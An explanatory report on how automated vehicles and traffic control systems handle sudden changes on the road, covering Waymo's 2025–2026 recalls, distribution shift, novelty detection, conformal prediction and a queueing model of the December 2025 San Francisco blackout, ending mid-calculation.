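# Autonomous vehicles and real-time transport control: failure under unexpected change, oversight and assurance

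## What does it mean for a transport system to react in real time?

Transport control means deciding how vehicles move over a shared network of roads, tracks or airspace. Computers now do much of this work. They drive robotaxis (taxis with no human driver), plan routes for human drivers, adjust traffic lights to the flow of cars, and help signallers and air traffic controllers keep trains and aircraft apart. These systems work in real time, which in engineering has more to do with meeting a deadline than with speed. A response must arrive while it still fits the situation. A car braking for a pedestrian has a fraction of a second to respond, while traffic lights adapting to the morning rush have several minutes.

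Networks also change without warning, as when police close a street, a storm floods an underpass, or a power cut turns off the traffic signals. Every controller acts on outdated information until it receives an update, and some have no suitable response even then.

Much of the vocabulary for automated road vehicles comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary standard from an association of engineers. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together can perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis, even if only under stated conditions. The sensors, computers and programs that drive a Waymo robotaxi form an ADS. Automatic emergency braking is not an ADS, because it acts only for a moment and leaves the driving to a person.

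### The control loop at three levels

Controllers of this kind repeat a cycle called the control loop. The system senses (takes measurements), estimates what is where and what will probably happen next, decides on an action, acts, and observes the result through new measurements, which begin the next cycle. In a car, for example, the system might estimate from camera images that a cyclist is twenty metres ahead and drifting left. Observing the result lets the system correct errors. If the car brakes too gently, the next measurement shows the gap still shrinking, and the car brakes harder. But the system can correct only the errors that new measurements reveal, and software that misreads a row of cones may well misread it again a tenth of a second later.

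The distance a vehicle covers during a delay is its speed multiplied by the delay. At 50 km/h a car travels about 14 metres a second, so it covers 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second and 1.7 kilometres in two minutes.

The control loop inside a single vehicle runs in fractions of a second. SAE International, following J. A. Michon, divides driving into operational effort (split-second corrections to steering and braking), tactical effort (overtaking, changing lanes, choosing a speed) and strategic effort (deciding whether, when and where to go, and by which route). An automated driving system (ADS) performs the operational and tactical parts.

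In a robotaxi service, the fleet operator makes most of the strategic decisions, using software that matches cars to passengers and may also plan routes. The software's loop takes seconds to minutes. Its measurements are position reports and trip requests, and its actions are new destinations or routes for particular cars. A navigation app runs a similar loop with less authority, since a human driver can ignore its advice.

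A network controller governs the infrastructure that all vehicles share. On a railway, it sets routes and clears signals. In air traffic control, it issues headings, heights and speeds. On city streets, it changes the traffic lights. SCOOT, a widely used street system that British engineers developed in the early 1980s, responds to traffic automatically, so it does not need signal plans prepared in advance (Traffic Advisory Leaflet, *The "SCOOT" Urban Traffic Control System*, 1999).

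An optimiser is the part of a control system that chooses actions to improve a goal. SCOOT's optimisers aim to reduce delay and stops. One shifts the time at which a junction's lights change by up to four seconds. Another adjusts the lag between neighbouring junctions so that a group of cars meets successive green lights, and a third changes the length of the whole cycle. Adaptive systems typically renew their plans every three to five minutes, according to *Road Network Operations*, a manual from the World Road Association (PIARC).

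### A street closed without notice

Suppose a water main bursts and police put cones across a city street at eight in the morning, before anyone has entered the closure into a computer.

The first robotaxi to turn the corner has a planned route that runs through the cones. According to Waymo's help page, its cars plan each route in advance from a map and change it when they meet an obstruction. Waymo (2020) says that a car detects a changed road by comparing live sensor data with its onboard map, then reroutes itself and sends the change to the operations centre and the rest of the fleet. The first car therefore has the best available information about the spot with the cones, but almost none about the streets beyond its sensors.

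Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes what happens when a car's software cannot determine which lane a set of traffic cones closes. The car sends a question to a human agent, who can watch live video from its exterior cameras, rewind it, and view a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected. The agent answers the question, marks a lane as closed or proposes a path. The automated driving system (ADS) evaluates the reply and remains in control throughout. This is remote assistance, in which a distant human sends information or advice to a vehicle that keeps driving itself. In remote driving, the distant human steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle directly. SAE International gives the example of a remote driver using a wireless link to bring a delivery vehicle back to its yard after it has broken down on a campus road.

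At eight o'clock, the fleet operator does not know about the closure, so its software keeps assigning trips along the street. The operator can learn of it from the first car's report or from an official. California adopted rules for official notices in April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that local emergency officials may send manufacturers an electronic geofencing message, which marks an area as closed to automated vehicles. The manufacturer then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave, though a car boxed in by other traffic may take longer to get out.

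Human drivers who follow a navigation app depend on someone entering road closures into it. Waze lets approved partners do this. A real-time closure then appears on the map immediately, and the app stops sending traffic there. Drivers who set off a minute before the closure was entered may already be in the queue.

The traffic-light controller covers the widest area but has the least information about the cause. Its detectors register that cars have stopped arriving from one street and are queuing on two others. A count of zero is equally consistent with a closed road, a broken detector or a quiet hour. The optimiser can still move green time in small steps towards the busier approaches, but it cannot determine that the street will stay shut until noon. For several minutes, the three levels therefore act on different information about the same street.

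### Which parts are learned

Programmers write the rules of conventional software, and an engineer can trace them line by line. In a learned system, engineers write a training procedure that adjusts a model's numerical parameters until its outputs match examples or earn a high score. The evidence about a learned model comes mostly from its behaviour in tests.

Most of Waymo's driving software is learned. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one model that fuses camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data for fast reactions, and another, a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, that interprets unusual scenes from camera images. If a vehicle is on fire ahead and the lane beside it is clear, the first model finds room to pass, while the second can supply a signal that prompts the car to turn round. A third component uses both outputs to predict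 what other road users will do and generate the car's path. The full models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to reproduce their behaviour. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) acknowledges that vision-language models are also too slow for real-time control, and they serve only as a source of hints.

Learned systems are exposed to distribution shift, a difference between the situations in their training data and those that arise in use. An example is a police officer directing traffic by hand around a collision, if the training data contains few such scenes. Waymo cites this as a situation for the slower model, whose broader training may cover what the driving data lacks.

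A protection layer is a separate part that blocks unsafe actions, whatever the optimiser outputs. Waymo has an onboard validation layer that checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law and rejects those that risk a collision. The company describes this layer as independent and AI-based, so it is not a short list of hand-written rules. In the 2025 description, the component that generates the car's path also generates signals for validating it. If the check relies on those signals, it could also miss an object that the learned model misses.

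A runtime monitor checks a running system against stated conditions and raises an alarm or triggers a change of behaviour. The validation layer does this for planned paths. Another monitor might compare the car's actual course with the commanded one. In an example from SAE International, a faulty brake pulls a car to the left, and the ADS detects the deviation, corrects the steering and continues in a restricted mode until it can stop.

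Network control has stayed closer to conventional software. The original SCOOT estimates delays and stops with a traffic model that engineers specified. Railway interlockings, which prevent signals from admitting two trains to conflicting routes, traditionally follow fixed logic. But the current version of SCOOT, SCOOT 8AI, adds AI predictions of congestion, according to *SCOOT*, the product page of its developer, TRL Software. SCOOT is used in over 350 towns and cities, according to the same page.

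### Who takes over, and within what limits

SAE International sorts driving automation into numbered levels by how the work is divided between person and machine. At Level 0 a person does all the driving, perhaps with momentary help. Level 1 automates either steering or speed and Level 2 automates both, while the driver supervises throughout. A Level 3 system performs the whole driving task, but a person must stay ready to take over when the system requests it. A Level 4 system needs no such person and brings the vehicle to a stop by itself if something fails. Waymo describes its fifth-generation system as Level 4, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a report by the US accident investigator NTSB. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the system to do, and the level does not measure how well the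 system drives.

Level 4 applies only inside an operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which engineers designed the system. One of the standard's examples is a truck that carries parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, on prescribed roads and only by day. The limits of an ODD can be unclear. A highway system that needs visible lane lines may get through a short stretch of faded lines by using its map and the car in front, but have to hand over control if the lines are missing for longer.

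People write the list of conditions that makes up an ODD, while distribution shift depends on what the training data contained, so leaving the ODD and encountering distribution shift need not coincide. SAE International gives the example of a Level 4 vehicle that meets unannounced roadworks within its ODD and cannot get past without help. The burst water main is a similar case, since it happens on an ordinary city street on an ordinary morning, but the arrangement of cones and hoses may resemble nothing in the training data.

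A system's fallback is the behaviour it switches to when its normal mode is unavailable or unsafe. For example, a Level 4 car with a failing sensor could pull onto the shoulder, switch on its hazard lights and call for assistance.

### Faults, design errors and gaps

Fallbacks have to cope with three kinds of trouble. The first is a random fault, in which a working part breaks, such as when a radar unit fails or a tyre bursts. Backup parts are a good defence. If each of two independent computers has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a trip, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million.

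That multiplication holds only if the failures are independent. A design error is present in every copy from the start, so a spare computer running the same program will compute the same wrong answer. This is one form of common-cause failure, in which several units fail at once because they share a trigger, a component or a design. Another is a mobile-network outage that cuts off every robotaxi in a district from its remote helpers.

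A gap in the design is harder to test for. Every part works as its makers intended, but the system has no adequate response because nobody foresaw the situation or the training data did not include it. It can be hard to tell afterwards which category a failure belongs to. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. In its defect report, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, the company blamed software that wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. Wrong priorities are a design error, but a failure to recognise the zone could be either a design error or a gap in the training data.

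### Where stopping is safe

Railway engineers can deal with many faults simply by stopping the train. A train held at a red signal is in a safe place because the signalling also holds the next train behind it. A design is fail-safe if it enters a safe state when something breaks. For example, a fail-safe signal shows red when it loses its controlling input.

On a motorway, nothing holds back the traffic behind a stopped car. On a dry road, an attentive driver approaching it at 110 km/h (30.6 metres a second) needs about 46 metres to react, assuming 1.5 seconds, and another 67 metres to brake at 7 metres per second squared, or about 113 metres in total. An aeroplane in flight cannot stop at all, because its wings need forward speed to produce lift. Vehicles that cannot safely stop at once need fail-operational design, which keeps essential functions working after a fault for long enough to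 reach somewhere safe. SAE International describes one Level 4 car that switches to a backup power source and another that switches to a spare computing module. The vehicle may also have a last-resort function that stops it wherever it is if the backup fails too.

When a trip cannot or should not continue, a Level 4 car should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The definition is loose. A car can meet it by leaving the active lanes of a freeway before stopping or, depending on the failure and the surroundings, by stopping in its current lane. A post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2022) proposed ranking the possible stopping places, from an active lane through narrow and wide shoulders to a parking lot or the front of a hospital emergency department.

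In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that a car which pauses in an active lane to wait for remote assistance, in a way a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3. His argument is strongest for a car in working order, because one that has lost its steering may have no better option than to stop where it is. The wording of the rules is also changing. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a draft amendment from May 2026 that uses the term "mitigated" risk condition. The amendment concerned a United Nations regulation on automated driving systems, which the same source records governments adopting that June as No. 185.

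### Safety and availability

Safety means that the system does no harm, and availability means that the service keeps running. A railway with every signal at red has almost no risk of collision but carries nobody. In May 2026, Waymo gave up availability to reduce risk. It suspended rides on all US freeways and paused service in Atlanta while it worked on software for construction zones and flooded roads, and it paused service in Dallas and Houston ahead of severe weather (Tolomia, 2026, *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service*).

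Giving up service does not always improve safety. Cars that stop in traffic lanes, as robotaxis did in San Francisco and Wuhan, can block ambulances and each other, endangering people who aren't passengers. How cautious a fallback should be therefore depends on where the vehicle is and how many others are stopping too.

Developers set out their reasoning on such matters in a safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to enter the market. California now requires manufacturers to provide one covering hardware, software and operations. A safety case for daytime driving on city streets would not by itself justify night driving on freeways.

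US law provides for recalls, in which a manufacturer formally corrects a safety defect in vehicles already on the road. A software recall usually doesn't require a visit to a garage. According to the NTSB, Waymo notified the US road safety regulator on 10 December 2025 of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles, after reports of its cars passing stopped school buses. Waymo owns its fleet, so no private owners can delay such an update.

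## Why do automated vehicles mishandle changes on the road?

Recalls leave a public record of how automated vehicles fail. A US manufacturer that finds a safety defect reports it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, on a form called a Part 573 report. The form has spaces for the defect, its cause, the events that led to the recall and the remedy. Four of the reports Waymo filed in 2026 concern cars that mishandled a change on the road. Waymo left the cause blank in the reports on flooding and freeway construction, so explanations of those failures rest partly on inference.

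### A weak response to a detected hazard

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The road was in San Antonio, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026). Waymo defined the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop for such water on higher-speed roads. The recall covered all 3,791 of Waymo's vehicles that could run without a driver.

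Perception worked at least partly here, and the error was in the choice of action. The mention of higher-speed roads suggests why. Stopping on a fast road is also dangerous, so a planner that weighs the two risks could choose to drive through.

Suppose that driving into deep water does 100 units of harm, while stopping does 5 on a quiet street and 30 on a fast road. If the car estimates a 20% chance of deep water, the expected harm of continuing is 0.2 × 100 = 20. That is more than 5 but less than 30, so the car stops on the quiet street and continues on the fast road. The same chance of deep water leads to opposite actions, and if the harm estimates are wrong, better sensors will not correct the decision.

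Another explanation fits equally well. Human drivers meet far more shallow puddles than deep floods, and they usually slow down and drive through. A planner trained on human driving could have learned to do the same in water of any depth. The filing does not show which explanation is right, or whether either is.

On the day of the event, Waymo's first remedy used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. This shrinks the operational design domain (ODD) but doesn't change how a car responds when it reaches floodwater. Weather controls would also do little about flooding from a burst water main in dry weather. NHTSA treated the remedy as unfinished and required Waymo to describe the final one in an amended report.

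### Entering a closed lane

The freeway construction recall, 26E035, covers 3,871 vehicles and at least 13 incidents. Six happened in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes a Waymo car in each driving past signs announcing a closed ramp and into a construction zone. Road authorities had planned these closures, so the information existed before the cars arrived. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes, including some to improve its awareness of closures.

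The other seven were the Bay Area incidents of 18 May, when cars drove between cones. The total of 13 is a minimum, because Waymo's safety committee also considered "other events" that the report does not list.

Waymo joined two explanations with "and/or", but failing to recognise a construction zone is a very different error from giving the wrong hazard priority. In the first case, the software may detect every cone in a row without inferring that together they close the lane, so it treats the gaps between them as room to drive. In the second, it may recognise the barrier and still steer through it because it has ranked a merging car or a stopped vehicle as the greater danger.

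A passenger's account of one incident in May is consistent with either error. The passenger, Elliot Slade, told reporters that the lanes were merging, with construction signs, lights and police ahead, and that the car sped up, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Police chased the car, which eventually left the highway for a residential neighbourhood. The car may have sped up because it had not recognised the zone and took the lane ahead for open road, or it may have been trying to get clear of the merging traffic. Only its internal records could show which.

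The repair also does not show whether the cars failed to recognise construction zones or ranked them too low against other hazards, because Waymo's new software changed both. The update makes the car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, and respond better to emergency vehicles there. Waymo improved its handling of planned closures too, and made more remote assistance available after a car enters a zone. It began resuming freeway service on 25 June, and by 29 June all its driverless vehicles had the update.

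Closed lanes caused trouble again in the autumn, when Waymo recorded eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The resulting recall, number 26E086, appears to cover the entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries and attributed the incidents to unusual circumstances, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, but that explains little about the mechanism. When it filed the recall, Waymo was still developing a remedy and had stopped using freeways nationwide after California barred it from those in the state.

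A road closure may have no cones. On 6 November, the California Highway Patrol held back traffic on Interstate 280 so that workers could clear debris. In this manoeuvre, which officers call a traffic break, patrol cars form the barrier. A Waymo car approached the line of stopped vehicles and edged towards an opening near the patrol cars. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes how an officer swerved into the gap and the Waymo moved back into its lane. The Highway Patrol had no contact with Waymo before or after the event.

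A human driver knows not to overtake a line of police cars blocking a freeway, but a planner that treats the police cars as slow vehicles may try to pass through the gap beside them. Marking the closure on a map would not help for long, because the closure moves along the road and ends within minutes.

### Losing an instruction when its source is hidden

Recall 26E087, which concerns manual traffic control, followed a collision on 8 May 2026 at a junction where officers were directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer from the car. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a summary of the filing on the car news site AutoSpies, gives this sequence. The Reuters report in The Straits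 Times confirms that the car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer.

AutoSpies concludes that the car apparently forgot the instruction, which is plausible but is the site's own inference. The software might have kept no record of the command once the officer was gone, or kept one that expired after a few seconds. It might also have still had the record but given more weight to a junction that looked empty. Each of these would produce the same movement of the car.

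The case shows why a driving system needs memory as well as vision. Most of what a car must react to, such as a red light or a pedestrian in the road, is visible at the moment it matters. An officer's hand signal lasts only a second or two, but the order stays in force until the officer changes it, so the system must store the order as part of its estimate of the situation. The order may also matter most when the car's view is poor, since an officer in the junction can often see vehicles that are hidden from the car.

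A designer could make the car obey every stop command until it detects a signal to proceed. That would probably have prevented this collision, but the car would wait indefinitely if the officer walked away or a truck blocked its view of the signal to proceed. A workable rule needs some way to end the wait, perhaps a question to a remote assistant. Waymo rolled out its correction between mid-September and 6 November, but the press accounts do not describe how it works.

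The cars in the school-bus recall of December 2025 also responded correctly at first but ended the response too early. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus would set off again before the bus had switched off its flashing lights or folded away its stop arm.

### How distribution shift affects driving

Several of these failures could involve distribution shift, a mismatch between a model's training data and the conditions in which it is used. This mismatch causes trouble because training adjusts a model to reduce its average error over a large collection of examples. If one kind of scene makes up a fraction f of the examples, and the model's error rate on it is e, that kind of scene adds f × e to the average.

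Suppose that closures of a certain shape make up one in 100,000 training scenes, and the model gets every one of them wrong. These mistakes add only 0.001 percentage points to its average error rate, so training does little to correct them, and a test on more data with the same mixture of scenes will barely detect them. But when a road crew sets up such a closure one night, the mixture of scenes on that road changes while the model stays the same, and every car that arrives faces a scene the model gets wrong.

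Freeway closures are a plausible example of distribution shift. Waymo began adding freeway driving to its service in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles only in 2025, according to CBS News. Its cars have presumably encountered many cones on city streets but fewer that close a lane at freeway speed. Waymo has not said how much of its training data shows such scenes, so outsiders cannot confirm that distribution shift caused the incidents. A poorly chosen priority, by contrast, would cause failures in familiar scenes too.

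Distribution shift affects each stage of driving differently. In perception, an object may fit none of the model's categories, and the model may assign it to the closest one with high confidence. Deep water can look like a wet road because both reflect the sky and hide the surface beneath. The model can also misinterpret familiar objects when their meaning depends on how they are arranged, as with traffic cones.

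At the prediction stage, the system forecasts what other road users will do. It learns from recorded traffic, in which drivers mostly keep to their lanes and workers rarely walk on freeways. In a construction zone, vehicles may reverse, cross a painted line or wait in a lane for an hour. The system can locate each vehicle accurately but still forecast the wrong movement, and it then bases its plan on that forecast.

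Planning is also difficult because the car's own actions affect what it meets next. For example, a planner may be trained on recordings of good drivers, which contain few examples of how to leave a closed lane safely because good drivers stay out of them. If the planner enters a closed lane by mistake, its training has barely covered the situation, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

One mistake can lead to many more if it takes an automated vehicle into situations its training didn't cover. Suppose a planner makes ten decisions a second, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, and the car takes ten seconds to pass a construction zone. The planner makes 100 decisions in that time. If the car recovers at once from every mistake, the expected number of wrong decisions is 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01. If a mistake instead takes the car so far outside its training that every later decision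 in the passage is also wrong, an error at the start results in 100 wrong decisions and an error halfway through results in about 50. The expected number rises to roughly 0.0001 × 100² ÷ 2 = 0.5, which is fifty times as many.

Real systems fall between these extremes. The calculation helps explain why a car should slow down once it detects that it may already be in a construction zone, a change Waymo made in June. Slowing down limits the possible consequences of the first mistake, though it does not prevent it.

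Engineers can measure the effect of distribution shift directly by driving the same route twice in a simulator and changing only one thing, such as closing a lane with cones. Any consistent difference in the results comes from that change. The test covers only the changes that someone thought to include, and simulated water or police officers may differ from real ones in ways that affect a learned model's behavior.

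The recalls provide rougher evidence from real roads. In June, Waymo updated its software to recognise freeway construction zones better. By November, three of its cars had again entered construction zones, in separate incidents in Burlingame, California, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. The update therefore did not cover every kind of closure the cars later met. It may still have helped, but nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how many closures the cars passed correctly. The recalls also differ in scope, since only the November one included sixth-generation vehicles.

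### How a system can notice something unfamiliar

If a car detected that a scene was unlike its training data, it could slow down or request help before acting on a bad estimate. Engineers call this novelty detection, or out-of-distribution detection, and a learned model doesn't do it automatically. A model that sorts scenes into "lane open" and "lane closed" will assign one of those labels to any image, including one of a flooded lane, possibly with high confidence.

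One method is to train several models, together called an ensemble, on the same data from different random starting points and compare their answers. The training data pushes the models towards the same answer in familiar scenes, but their answers tend to spread out in unfamiliar ones, where the data provides less guidance.

Suppose five models estimate the probability that a lane is open. On an ordinary road they give 0.97, 0.95, 0.98, 0.96 and 0.97, with a standard deviation of about 0.01. At an odd arrangement of cones they give 0.95, 0.30, 0.80, 0.15 and 0.60, with a standard deviation of about 0.30. The wide spread in the second set shows that the models have little basis for an answer, although their average of 0.56 would on its own suggest that the lane is slightly more likely to be open than closed.

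The models in an ensemble are not guaranteed to disagree when they are wrong. All five learned from the same examples, so they can have the same gaps in what they learned and give the same wrong answer, which is a common-cause failure. Running several large models also takes computing power, which is scarce in a car.

Another approach gives each scene an out-of-distribution score, which measures how much the scene differs from the training data. The system might convert the image into a list of numerical features and measure the distance to the nearest training examples. It raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold, which engineers can set so that, say, only one in 1,000 familiar scenes exceeds it. This controls false alarms as long as ordinary driving resembles the data used to set the threshold. It does not show how many novel scenes the system will catch, because engineers have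 no representative sample of unforeseen scenes to test it on.

Novelty scores also do not measure danger. A bus with a strange advertisement may get a high score but be harmless. At the junction on 8 May, the view before the collision may have had a low score because the junction appeared clear. A detector that examined each image separately would probably not have raised an alarm. In the San Antonio flood, the car had already detected the hazard, so an alarm would have added little unless it triggered a stronger response.

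Conformal prediction offers a firmer mathematical guarantee. It uses an existing model's past errors to put a margin around each new prediction. Suppose a model forecasts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds. Engineers collect 999 forecasts on data not used in training, measure how far each one missed, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. If the 950th error is 1.2 metres, they draw a circle with a radius of 1.2 metres around every new forecast. The pedestrian will be inside the circle at least 95% of the time.

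If the new case comes from the same source as the 999 old ones, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ordering of all 1,000, so the chance that it falls in the first 950 places is at least 95%. In general, with n past errors and a permitted miss rate of α, the margin is the error in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The proof doesn't depend on how the model works, so it applies to a neural network as well as to a simple formula.

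The guarantee applies only to the average over all cases. If construction zones make up 2% of the forecasts, the circle could miss every pedestrian in a construction zone and still be right 95% of the time overall. The guarantee also requires new cases to resemble the old ones statistically, and distribution shift breaks that condition. Some versions of the method adjust the margin as errors occur, which can keep the long-run miss rate near its target even when conditions change. However, they adjust only after an error, and the first error may cause a crash.

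The same ranking can produce a novelty alarm. The system compares a new scene's score with those of n familiar scenes and raises an alarm if the new score is among the most extreme. Engineers can then limit the average false-alarm rate on familiar scenes to any α they choose, provided n is large enough. Like the other methods, this one does not guarantee a detection rate for unfamiliar scenes.

Even a small false-alarm rate, α, can produce many false alarms. A system that checks one scene a second makes 3,600 checks an hour, so an α of 5% would mean about 180 false alarms an hour. Reducing that to one every two hours would require an α of about 1 in 7,200, and therefore at least 7,199 familiar scenes for comparison.

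### Why most alarms would be false

A good detector can still produce mostly false alarms if the events it is meant to detect are rare. For example, if a car meets one novel event in every 100 hours of driving, a detector that catches 95% of such events and raises one false alarm every two hours will produce, on average, 50 false alarms for each novel event.

In 100 hours, the detector raises 50 false alarms and, on average, 0.95 true ones, so about 2% of its alarms are real (0.95 ÷ 50.95). The 95% figure is the share of novel events that set off an alarm, which people easily confuse with the share of alarms caused by a novel event.

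If the car stopped at every alarm, it would stop without good reason every two hours. Together, 3,000 such cars on the road would make 1,500 unnecessary stops an hour, some in traffic lanes. If the cars called a remote assistant instead, about 49 of every 50 calls would be false alarms, and the staff might come to expect a false alarm each time.

Engineers can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the detector then misses more real events. For half of all alarms to be real without the detector missing more events, false alarms would have to fall about 53-fold, from 50 to 0.95 per 100 hours. The detector in the example already misses one novel event in every 2,000 hours, which across 3,000 cars is an average of 1.5 missed events an hour.

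Requiring an alarm to last for several seconds removes some brief errors but delays the car's response. At 40 mph, a car travels about 36 metres in two seconds. The car can also match its response to the strength of the evidence. It slows a little at a weak alarm, which does almost no harm if the alarm is false, and stops or calls for help if the doubt remains as it gets closer. Slowing helps only if the car uses the extra time to reconsider, and in San Antonio the Waymo car slowed for the water and then drove into it.

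## Why can a whole fleet stop at once?

If robotaxis stalled independently of one another, large numbers would almost never stall at the same time. Suppose 800 are driving in a city and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stalling in any hour. On average 0.8 cars stall per hour, and the chance that ten or more stall in the same hour is about 1 in 70 million.

Now suppose all 800 cars also depend on one server that fails once in 10,000 hours (about 14 months), and that every car stops when it does. This adds 800 ÷ 10,000 = 0.08 stalls an hour, which raises the average only from 0.8 to 0.88. A company could easily miss that change in its statistics, yet the city can now expect a common-cause failure to stop all 800 cars at once about every 14 months.

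Large numbers of robotaxis stopped in San Francisco in December 2025, in Wuhan in March 2026, and again in San Francisco in July 2026. Operators have published a detailed account of only the first stoppage.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it can cross and waits for the reply. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment and had not yet adapted them to its larger fleet, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

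Most crossings went well, and Waymo counted more than 7,000 dark signals that its cars got through that day. The trouble came from the number of requests for confirmation. According to Waymo's filing to the state regulator (Waymo, 2026), the first signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable problems with them for several hours. At about 3 pm, Waymo began calling cars back because its own facilities had lost power. By about 5 pm, requests for confirmation were far above their normal volume. Replies slowed, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 pm.

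The city's records show some earlier trouble. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it to make room for other units, according to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments. An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 pm met a disabled Waymo and arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo blocked a fire unit on Grant Avenue. A dispatcher trying to get that car moved was still on hold at 5:53 pm, 21 minutes after the city had first told robotaxi companies to avoid the area.

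The blackout weakened several defences at once. It knocked out traffic signals, overloaded the remote assistants with requests, cut power at Waymo's facilities and jammed the hotline that Waymo runs for emergency services. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times between about 3 pm and 8 pm and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The hotline had also failed during an emergency in June 2025, when five calls brought no effective response.

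SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers this an undercount, because staff put emergency work ahead of record-keeping. Reports peaked between 6 pm and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended rides. Suspending rides stops new trips, but cars already on the road still have to park or return to a depot, and some must cross junctions where the traffic lights are out to get there.

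Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, among 829 vehicles. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA (2026), the county transportation authority, reports that staff or first responders had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Its summary also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this appears to count stops as vehicles. Waymo cautions that ordinary congestion caused some of the stops. It has not published the length or location of each stop, so outsiders cannot tell how many blocked a traffic lane.

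Lost phone service may have contributed. The outage knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic signals, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and Smith suggested a loss of wireless contact as one possible explanation, though he said this was speculation. A complete loss of contact does not fit Waymo's account that a surge of requests overloaded the assistants, because the requests had to reach them. But patches of poor coverage could have made the delays worse.

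Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of automated vehicles, called the event an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars, according to Fortune (2025). Operational and software failures are hard to separate here, because the rule for sending a request is part of the software that every car runs. One car's extra caution causes a delay of a few seconds, but when hundreds of cars apply the same rule on the same evening, they can use up all the help available.

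### How a queue of requests holds up a fleet

A simple calculation shows how a whole fleet can stop at once. Waymo told a US senator in early 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. Suppose all 3,000 are driving and 800 of them are in the blackout area, close to the 829 in Waymo's filing. These numbers come from different months, and the 829 were not necessarily all there at once.

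The remaining details are assumptions. All requests join one queue, and assistants answer them in order of arrival, spending 30 seconds on each. A car normally sends one request per 30 minutes of driving, but in the blackout area it sends one every 5 minutes.

Each assistant takes 30 seconds to handle a request, so 70 assistants can answer 140 a minute. Let W be the average time in minutes from request to reply, including those 30 seconds. A car drives for 30 minutes and then waits W minutes, so it sends one request every 30 + W minutes. On a normal day there is almost no queue, so W is about 0.5 and the 3,000 cars send 3,000 ÷ 30.5, or about 98, requests a minute. This keeps the assistants busy 70% of the time.

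When the signals fail, keeping W at half a minute would mean answering 145 requests a minute from the blackout area and 72 from everywhere else. The total of about 218 is far above capacity, and at first the backlog grows by 80 or more cars a minute. It eventually levels off because a waiting car sends no further requests. The wait lengthens until demand has fallen to what the assistants can handle:

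800/(5 + W) + 2,200/(30 + W) = 140

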